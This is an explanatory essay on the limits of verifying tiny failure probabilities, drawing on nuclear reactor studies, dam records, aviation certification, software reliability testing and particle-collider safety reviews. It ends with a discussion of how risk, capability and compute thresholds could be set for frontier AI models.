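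The team then combined the possible releases with weather records and census data. They estimated that each plant had a 1 in 3 million chance per year of an accident that would soon kill 10 or more people, and a 1 in 100 million chance of one that would kill 1,000 or more. For 100 plants, the second figure becomes 1 in a million, which the summary compared with the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city. The team acknowledged that they could not prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the overall risk much.

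In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed event trees and fault trees and wanted the agency to use them more. They could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low. The study team had probably given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the figure, but had also dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which lowered it. Lewis and colleagues were sure only that the uncertainty in the figure was greater than a factor of five.

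The reviewers' most striking example is the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, all fail to go in. Each rod fails 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, they fail together 1 time in a million. Rasmussen's team multiplied these two estimates, took the square root and got 1 in a billion. The ordinary average of the two is 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote. They preferred to give a range rather than a single number in such cases.

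Understating the uncertainty can also make the risk look smaller. Rasmussen's team reported medians, whereas the NRC's later safety goals use means. The team usually assumed that the uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On that assumption, a median of 1 in 20,000 with an uncertainty factor of five gives a mean of about 1 in 12,000. If the factor were 25, the same median would give a mean of about 1 in 3,000, because the mean depends heavily on the highest values in the distribution.

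In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary of Rasmussen's study and said it did not consider the study's overall risk estimate reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accidents. Ten weeks later the core melted at Three Mile Island, after a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as major sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and rules hardly reflected this. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, inquiries into the accident recommended wider use of the method.

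The accident therefore restored the study's reputation, but it supported the study's list of possible accidents more than its estimate of the probability of a core melt. American plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5 percent, and even at the top of the stated range, 1 in 4,000, it was only about 12 percent.

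Some in the industry thought the estimate was far too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, although it also found the error range too narrow by a factor of 13. Dividing the mean by 12 gives about 1 in 150,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in the roughly 5,000 reactor-years the United States has accumulated would have been only about 3 percent.

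### Five plants in 1990

The NRC updated the work in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150. The report covers five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, the two that Rasmussen's team had studied. The analysts assessed outside events such as earthquakes only at these two. They varied the uncertain inputs together many times to see how much the results changed. The table gives some of the results, rounded.

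| Plant and cause of core damage | 5th percentile, per year | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, failures inside the plant | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Surry, earthquakes (Livermore laboratory's earthquake frequencies) | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Surry, earthquakes (electricity industry's frequencies) | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
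| Peach Bottom, failures inside the plant | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 77,000 |
| Peach Bottom, fire | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

For failures inside Surry, the top of the range is about 20 times the bottom, roughly the same spread that Lewis and colleagues had called too narrow in 1978. For earthquakes, the top is over 1,000 times the bottom when the Livermore earthquake frequencies are used. Switching between the two sets of earthquake frequencies alone changes the mean fivefold, enough to move Surry across the 1 in 10,000 benchmark.

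The NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000, partly because the analysts might have missed some events. The mean estimates for failures inside Peach Bottom and a third plant, Grand Gulf, were both below that level.

### Numbers from expert judgement

Every one of these calculations includes numbers that nobody has measured. Dam engineers often start with words and convert them with a scale such as 0.5 for "neutral", 0.1 for "unlikely" and 0.01 for "very unlikely". Suppose a team thinks it very unlikely that an earth dam has a serious flaw, unlikely that water would start carrying soil through it, and unlikely that the filter would fail to stop the soil. They are neutral about whether staff would notice in time. The product is

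0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000, which meets the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline if the figure is a yearly one. If the team moves each of the first two judgements up by one word, to "unlikely" and "neutral", the answer becomes 1 in 400.

The NRC used a formal procedure to collect expert judgments for NUREG-1150. Analysts defined each quantity precisely, trained panels of specialists in expressing uncertainty, and let them discuss the evidence. Each specialist then gave a range of values with probabilities, and the analysts averaged the results. This procedure records what each specialist believed and why, and it keeps one forceful specialist from deciding the result, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of them has.

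Researchers can test expert judgement by asking about quantities whose true values they know or will soon learn. In the 1970s, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven prominent geotechnical engineers how much more soil an embankment on soft clay could take before it failed. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. When a crew built the embankment up until it collapsed, the true value was outside all seven ranges. If the ranges had been accurate and independent, this would happen 1 time in 128. The engineers shared theories and were all judging the same embankment, so the result is weaker evidence than seven separate tests would be. It also shows that agreement among experts is weak evidence, since they can all be wrong for the same reason.

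The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts before combining their estimates. The experts answer questions whose answers the analyst knows, and the analyst gives more weight to those whose ranges are accurate and reasonably narrow. In studies that use this method, many experts give ranges that are too narrow, but the weighted combination usually does better than a typical expert. The test questions must concern things that somebody has observed, so a good score is weaker evidence that an expert can estimate the probability of events that nobody has observed.

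Lewis and colleagues defended expert judgement by pointing to horse racing, where the final betting odds match the results remarkably well over many races. They were more doubtful about events nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. Unlike bettors, who see the result of every race within minutes, experts get no feedback on such events. The same lack of feedback helps to explain why estimates of microbial growth on Mars could differ by ten orders of magnitude.

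Comparing nuclear plants of almost the same design is another way to check risk estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, compared the risk assessments of two such plants, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. The estimated probabilities of some events were 10 to 20 times higher at Callaway. Differences in equipment or location may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from how the analysts made their estimates.

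Analysts may also have a reason to prefer a particular result. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* that a very strict target could lead utilities to adjust their assessments, consciously or not, until the plant passes. They add that Japan's regulator mostly comments on these assessments and does not rigorously verify them itself.

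### The reactor record

By late 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 21,000 reactor-years. Much of the core melted in five of those reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

5 reactors ÷ 21,000 reactor-years ≈ 1 in 4,200

3 accidents ÷ 21,000 reactor-years ≈ 1 in 7,000

The rate per reactor is the one to compare with a core damage frequency. The uncertainty is better judged by counting three independent accidents, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400. Counting smaller partial melts, such as those at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the rate.

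If the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 had held worldwide, the expected number of accidents would have been about one, and the chance of three or more about 9 percent. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports that many countries now use 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark, often for new plants only. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 1 in 750, so past reactors almost certainly had a higher accident rate on average.

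The accident record's relevance to a particular plant today depends on which accidents are counted. One could argue that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima is evidence about a plant on a river in Ohio. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power when its cooling water boiled, which water-cooled reactors of the usual Western types do not do. It also had no full containment building, and its operators had switched off safety systems for a test. Fukushima was on a coast exposed to large tsunamis, and its sea wall was much too low.

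The argument for counting these accidents is that engineers can always find something special about each one, and if they exclude every accident once they understand it, the record will always look clean. The more general causes, such as managers postponing expensive work, exist in many countries. Zheng and colleagues note that Fukushima's owner put off tsunami protection in 2008. The reactors there were also of an American design that many US plants use.

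An estimate that excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima should also exclude the foreign reactor-years. That leaves one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years in the United States. The rate hardly changes, but the confidence interval now runs from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. Excluding the foreign accidents therefore weakens the evidence without making it more reassuring.

Owners have fixed many of the weaknesses behind past accidents, which is a better reason to expect fewer in future. How much these repairs reduce the risk is again a matter of judgement. According to Zheng and colleagues, Japanese utilities now report core damage frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion for particular outside events such as earthquakes and tsunamis. Higher sea walls and extra power supplies must have reduced the risk, but figures as low as 1 in 10 billion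 are credible only if a single disaster is very unlikely to defeat several safeguards at once, as one did in 2011.

### The dam record

Dams have failed often enough to allow a more detailed comparison. In the summer of 1997, a student at the Bureau of Reclamation compared the agency's new risk analyses with J. L. Von Thun's records of dams in the western United States. *Comparison of Failure Modes From Risk Assessment and Historical Data* (Tatalovich, 1998) gives average yearly probabilities for seven causes of failure.

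| Cause of failure | Historical rate, per million dam-years | Average in the risk analyses, per million | Analyses compared with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flowing over the top | 157 | 47 | 3 times lower |
| Erosion inside the dam (piping) | 95 | 32 | 3 times lower |
| Structural failure | 35 | 97 | 3 times higher |
| Foundation | 19 | 1,340 | 71 times higher |
| Spillway | 9 | 68 | 8 times higher |
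| Earthquake | 7 | 185 | 27 times higher |
| Sliding | 7 | 0.6 | 11 times lower |

The teams' estimates were lower than the historical rates for the two most common causes of failure and much higher for foundations and earthquakes. Few western dams have yet been through a severe earthquake, so the historical rate for earthquakes may be too low. The Bureau also had reason to begin with dams it was worried about, which would raise the average estimates even if each one were accurate. Tatalovich found that a few extreme estimates accounted for much of the gap and that the other estimates were fairly close to the historical rates.

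The analyses left out some causes of failure. For earth dams between 100 and 300 feet high and built after 1960, the historical rate of structural failure was 6 in 10,000 a year, but none of the analyses Tatalovich collected for such dams included structural failure. There may have been good reasons to omit it at each dam, but the records did not contain them.

### Wrong inputs and missing accidents

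A risk estimate can be wrong because analysts assigned the wrong probability to an accident on their list or because they left an accident off it. Wrong probabilities may be too high or too low, and more testing can correct them. Leaving out an accident always makes the total too low, and better data on the listed accidents will not reveal the omission. The published uncertainty range does not account for omitted accidents either, since analysts calculate it by varying the inputs they have.

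Oroville Dam in California, the tallest in the United States, is a clear case of an omission. On 7 February 2017 the concrete chute of its main spillway broke apart while carrying about a third of the flow it had handled in 1997. Operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, and the reservoir rose until it ran over an emergency spillway that had never been used. The dam held, but the hillside below the emergency spillway eroded so fast that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

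An independent forensic team reported in January 2018 that water had probably entered through cracks and joints in the chute and lifted a section of the concrete, which rested partly on weathered rock. Engineers had noticed cracks and heavy flows in the drains soon after the spillway was built, but came to regard them as normal. Repeated inspections and reviews had missed the danger, including workshops held to list the ways the dam could fail, so a more careful estimate for any failure already on the list would not have helped.

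A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Fire was a known hazard, but Rasmussen's team had not treated it as an important cause of core melts. The team kept only the accident paths that seemed likely enough to matter, so underestimating the chance that one cause would disable several systems could remove a whole path from the analysis.

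The team did add an analysis of the fire to their final report. The last four relief valves, which kept the pressure low enough for pumps to add water, had failed after five and a half hours. The team used a formula for random failures to calculate a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner. This analysis included the valve failure but ignored its cause. According to Lewis and colleagues, the valves had used up their shared supply of compressed air. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have about a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

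Lewis's group disagreed about how much it mattered that some accidents had been left out of the 1975 estimate. Some members thought including them would raise the estimate by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, a physicist, doubted that anyone could be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. The later estimate for fires at Peach Bottom, 1 in 50,000 a year, fits the more optimistic view, because it would have added only 40 percent to the 1975 figure of 1 in 20,000. But the same omission can matter more when the calculated risk is lower. By 1990 the estimate for failures inside Peach Bottom had fallen to 1 in 220,000, and adding the fires makes the total more than five times as high.

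## How far a very small probability can be verified

An analyst who fears that a risk model omits some accidents can set the model aside and watch the system run. If each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure, the chance of no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible by setting this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

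After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the probability of failure per trial is below 1 in 1,000. One failure in n trials would raise the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Verifying a very small probability therefore takes a very long operating record. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year takes 30,000 reactor-years without a failure, which a fleet of 100 identical reactors would accumulate in 300 years. Showing that a rate is below 1 in a billion per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

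Even a good system would probably fail such a test. A reactor with a true accident rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 per year has a 95 percent chance of at least one accident in 30,000 years. For a 90 percent chance of no accidents in that time, its rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000 per year. The trials must also resemble future use. A hundred reactors that had each run for 300 years without a severe earthquake would provide little evidence about how they would behave in one.

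### Civil aviation's 1 in a billion

Aviation's limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour comes from the British certification of Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the derivation. In the 1960s the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls:

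allowed rate for all systems = 0.000001 × 0.1 = 1 in 10 million

allowed rate for each condition = 0.0000001 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The regulator assumed there were a hundred conditions because adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical. Sassofia (2024), a firm that trains aviation staff, describes that number as "assumed, arbitrarily".

If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour, together they would cause one accident per million flight-hours, which was previously the rate from all causes combined. Even with 100, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could have a 3 in 10,000 chance a year of a catastrophic systems failure, three times the reactor benchmark for core damage. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules apply the same limit to some vertical take-off aircraft, a new type with little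 accident history.

No manufacturer could demonstrate by flying that an aircraft meets the limit. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight-hours. If a given failure condition never occurred in those hours, the record would show only that its rate was below 1 in 30 million per flight-hour.

Like reactor analysts, manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the more frequent failures of individual parts. Suppose a pump fails once in a million hours, and its standby is out of order 1 time in 1,000. If the two are independent, both are unavailable once in a billion hours. Showing the pump's rate takes 3 million failure-free hours, which 1,000 airliners fly in a year, and showing the standby's takes 3,000 successful checks. The calculation needs a thousandth of the flying that a direct test would, but it is valid only if the two failures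 are independent. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for anything that could disable both, such as a fire, a burst tyre or the same maintenance error.

The FAA also prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or matter only in extremely rare conditions. Inspectors can check this from the design without calculating a probability. The FAA says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, and that meeting the numeric limit is not enough if experience indicates the failure can happen. It accepts up to 3 in a billion as "on the order of" 1 in a billion.

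The FAA does not think anyone can usefully quantify pilots' errors. If a warning is recognizable and the workload is reasonable, analysts may assume that the crew responds correctly. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it within seconds, so it had not classed the failure as catastrophic. The ban on catastrophic single failures and the 1 in a billion limit therefore did not apply. Congress later told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so.

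### Why software is harder to test

Physical parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software fails when an input triggers a mistake that has been in the code from the start. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines several ways to avoid hundreds of thousands of years of testing. Running many copies of a program at once doesn't shorten the testing enough. If the program has a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

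Another approach is to extrapolate from progress in debugging. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed one mistake, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after they removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that removing 23 mistakes would make the program reliable enough. But by then the remaining mistakes would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

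Testers find the mistakes that cause frequent failures first, so further testing improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system. Twelve times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new mistake, and checking for one takes another long test.

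Developers can also have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails once in 1,000 runs. A given pair would fail together once in a million runs if failures were independent, but here they do so once in 10,000.

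John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. Critics disputed the experiment, but other researchers confirmed its main conclusion. For very reliable software, no practical experiment could show that failures are independent enough. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours on average, a test lasting 100 years has about an 8 percent chance of catching a joint failure.

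Testing is more practical for software that acts only occasionally, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown program, because engineers can simulate many years of emergencies in a few months. Showing that the program fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies takes 30,000 simulated ones without a failure, or about 208 days if each takes ten minutes. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not let assessors assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. This limit is close to what testing can support, provided the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

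The standards that certifiers use for airliner software set no failure probability, because their writers found no estimation method they could trust. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a similar explanation from the current standard, DO-178C. Certifiers instead check how developers specified, reviewed and tested the program. The calculation behind the 1-in-a-billion figure therefore covers failures of parts but not the chance of a mistake in the software.

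### What earlier evidence can add

The 3/n rule uses only the test results, but assessors usually know something else about a system. Bayesian statisticians express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before testing, and then update it with the results. For one simple family of priors, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use reduces to

median time to the next failure = b + t

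where t is the number of failure-free hours in the test and b is the number of hours' worth of credit that the prior provides. With no earlier evidence, b is zero, so after 1,000 failure-free hours there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. To reach a median of a million hours after the same test, an assessor needs b to be 999,000. In that case, 99.9 percent of the result comes from the prior.

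The credit might come from the developer's record. If the assessor started with no opinion about the developer, and n earlier programs have all met the target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the new program misses the target. Even this result assumes that the new program resembles the earlier ones and that somebody has shown the earlier ones met the target, which is itself very hard.

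Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor assume less. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the worst result among all the priors that fit them, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an early formal treatment, considers the simple case of a single expert's claim.

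Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a shutdown program fails in at most 1 in 10,000 emergencies. In the worst case, the remaining 1 percent is the chance of a program that always fails:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

The assessor must then assume a failure probability of about 1 in 99, nearly all of which comes from the expert's doubt. If the program passes 10,000 simulated emergencies, this worst-case probability falls to just above 1 in 10,000, because a much worse program would almost certainly have failed. More testing could not bring it below 1 in 10,000, since the expert's claim allows the failure probability to be exactly that.

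To get a lower figure, the expert must make a stronger claim. If the expert is 90 percent sure that the program has no faults, the worst case after 10,000 successful tests is about 1 in 250,000, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for an assessor with no prior evidence. But justifying 90 percent from the developer's record would take eight earlier programs, all free of faults, and testing cannot prove that any program is fault-free. Even with 90 percent confidence, showing a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour would take about 39 million failure-free hours, or 4,500 years.

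Later work makes the method more conservative. The 2022 paper allows for tests whose results depend on one another, which matters if, for example, 10,000 tests only repeat the same 1,000 situations. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) takes the worst result over a collection of inference problems. These methods prevent assessors from gaining confidence through a convenient choice of prior, but assessors still have to justify the beliefs they put in.

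### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Very small calculated risks also depend on the calculation being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The overall probability is

risk if sound × chance it is sound + risk if flawed × chance it is flawed

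Suppose a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. It would have been almost the same even if the report had calculated a risk of zero. An argument of this quality can support a limit of 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in 10 million.

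An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is more likely too low than too high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists have also made serious errors when the stakes were high. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

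The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. It should reflect what someone would believe about the danger without the argument, and many flaws would not change the conclusion. If this risk were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall probability would be only 2 in a billion. The formula therefore shows that a very low figure depends on an estimate of this risk, which the report has not made. It does not show that catastrophes are a thousand times more likely than reports say.

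One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that the true risk can be only slightly lower than 1 in a billion but could be much higher. They also accept that their own reasoning may be wrong. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that people should take the report at face value, the remaining 10 percent would raise the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

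A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. But two arguments that use the same theory can both fail if that theory is wrong.

### The particle-collider reviews

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. In the scenario that physicists examined most closely, a collision creates a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself until nothing else is left. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also wanted evidence that did not depend entirely on theory.

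Reviewers of collider safety found evidence in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist, so its survival is a failure-free test far longer than any laboratory could run. However, anything made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would be moving fast and might pass through harmlessly, while a collider can make particles that are almost at rest. Reviewers therefore had to make assumptions about how strangelets form and slow down.

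Wit Busza and colleagues calculated bounds from the survival of the Moon, and Arnon Dar and colleagues calculated theirs from how often stars explode. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied these bounds by the world's population of about 6 billion.

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound for ten years of operation | Expected deaths at that bound |
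|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Stars, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Stars, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

Kent complained mainly that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe had to be before an experiment could go ahead. Busza's group had first written that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed such reassurances and declined to say what bound would be acceptable. According to Kent, the US government had authorized the collider partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven apparently never sought a new authorization.

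Kent argued that the government would not have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so it should not accept a gamble with the same expected toll. For a stricter comparison, Kent used British rules for radioactive waste, which allow at most a 1 in a million chance a year of an event that might kill about five people:

0.000001 × 5 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10^15 a year

Counting future generations would make the limit another 10 million times stricter. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had discussed a much looser standard, which would accept an experiment if it were less likely to end humanity than an asteroid, a risk of roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one.

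The bounds are also weaker than they look. In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that the lunar bounds assume one dangerous strangelet would have been expected over the Moon's lifetime, which would still have left the Moon a 37 percent chance of surviving. Reaching the usual 95 percent confidence requires an expected number of three, as in the 3/n rule, which would triple the bounds.

The physicists reasonably replied that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. If current theory is right, the actual risk is zero, and Busza's group considered the theoretical arguments sufficient without the lunar evidence. Kent accepted that this argument might be defensible, but noted that physicists had originally given the public a different one.

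Kent was right that someone should choose the acceptable bound before the experiment, preferably someone with no stake in it. The proposed limit of 1 in 10^15 is less useful, because no single argument could show that an experiment meets it. Even if the argument has only a 1 in a million chance of being flawed, and the risk of irreversible harm if it is flawed is only 1 in a million, that leaves a risk of 1 in a trillion, which is a thousand times the limit.

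Dar's argument took about 30 steps, according to Ord and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the Earth's age relative to other planets, and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

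The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider was better protected against such flaws, because each argument covered the failure of the one before. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano considered whether the collider could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued first that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it were stable instead, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If stable black holes could lose their charge, cosmic rays would have made some that destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs, but astronomers still see these stars.

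Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it below 1 in 10^40 at a conference. That is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human argument. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified so low a value. The layered evidence from stars makes it more plausible, though they were right that the safety report contained no argument for it.

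The Large Hadron Collider's own record adds almost no evidence that it is safe. It began colliding protons in 2009, and by the 3/n rule, 16 years without a catastrophe show only that the yearly risk is below about 1 in 5. A catastrophe would also have left nobody to record it, so anyone able to check the record would find no catastrophe, whatever the risk had been.

### What assessors can check instead

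Assessors can test parts of the argument even when they cannot test its conclusion. With physical structures, they can check the margin of safety. If a beam holds 20 tonnes in a test, engineers can be confident that it will hold 10, because more weight puts more stress on it. Software tests don't support the same kind of inference, because a program that handles a million records correctly may still fail on one with an unusual date.

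Some assumptions can be tested on their own. Suppose a control system is safe as long as a broken sensor goes silent instead of sending false readings. Engineers can break sensors deliberately and count how many send false readings. If none did in 30,000 breakages, this would show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 breakages lead to false readings. If a sensor breaks once in 1,000 hours, and the analyst cautiously assumes that every false reading causes an accident, the accident rate is below 1 in 10 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating assumptions in this way because it makes the sources of doubt visible, though it does not reveal assumptions that nobody has noticed.

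Precursor events, the smaller failures that come before an accident, are common enough to count. If a model predicts one power cut per reactor every ten years, 100 reactors should have about 100 power cuts in a decade. If backup generators fail 1 time in 100, the first generator should fail in about one of those power cuts. If it fails in ten, the model is wrong, and the operators have learned this before any core has melted. They learn much less from the same 100 power cuts about a shared fault that disables every generator in 1 power cut out of 1,000.

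Reviewers can also examine the process that produced the estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend having separate teams repeat the calculation, and having one team make the assessment while an opposing team tries to demonstrate a danger. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to state exactly which properties they claim for a system and under what conditions, since no system is dependable in every respect. A reviewer can then look for a specific counterexample. These checks can expose a bad estimate, but a probability of 1 in a billion that passes them all has still been calculated rather than measured.

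## Risk thresholds proposed for frontier AI

Most AI developers rely on capability thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks. Once a model can do some dangerous task, the developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold would state the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. By not setting one, these developers avoid the problem of verifying that a probability is very small.

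Koessler and colleagues compare both with a third type, the compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk.

| Threshold | What someone has to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless |
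| Capability | How well the model does dangerous tasks | Ignores who would misuse the model and how well others could defend themselves |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Estimates are unreliable |

As with core damage and large releases at reactors, the quantities that are easier to measure are further from the harm. Koessler and colleagues would use compute to identify models that need scrutiny and capabilities to decide when safeguards are necessary. They would use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

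### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

In this method, someone chooses a risk threshold. Analysts then map how a model could lead to the harm and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross that threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to black out a large city, and that each attempt succeeds 1 time in 1,000 without help from AI. A regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a blackout:

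risk without the model = 20 × 0.001 = 2 percent

risk with a model that doubles the success rate = 20 × 0.002 = 4 percent

highest permitted success rate = 0.001 + 0.005 ÷ 20 = 0.00125

A model that doubles the success rate from 2% to 4% adds four times the allowed 0.5 percentage points. The capability threshold should therefore be set where a model's help would raise the success rate by a quarter, to 2.5%. If criminals began making 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the risk threshold would stay the same, but the capability threshold would have to drop to an increase of an eighth, to 2.25%.

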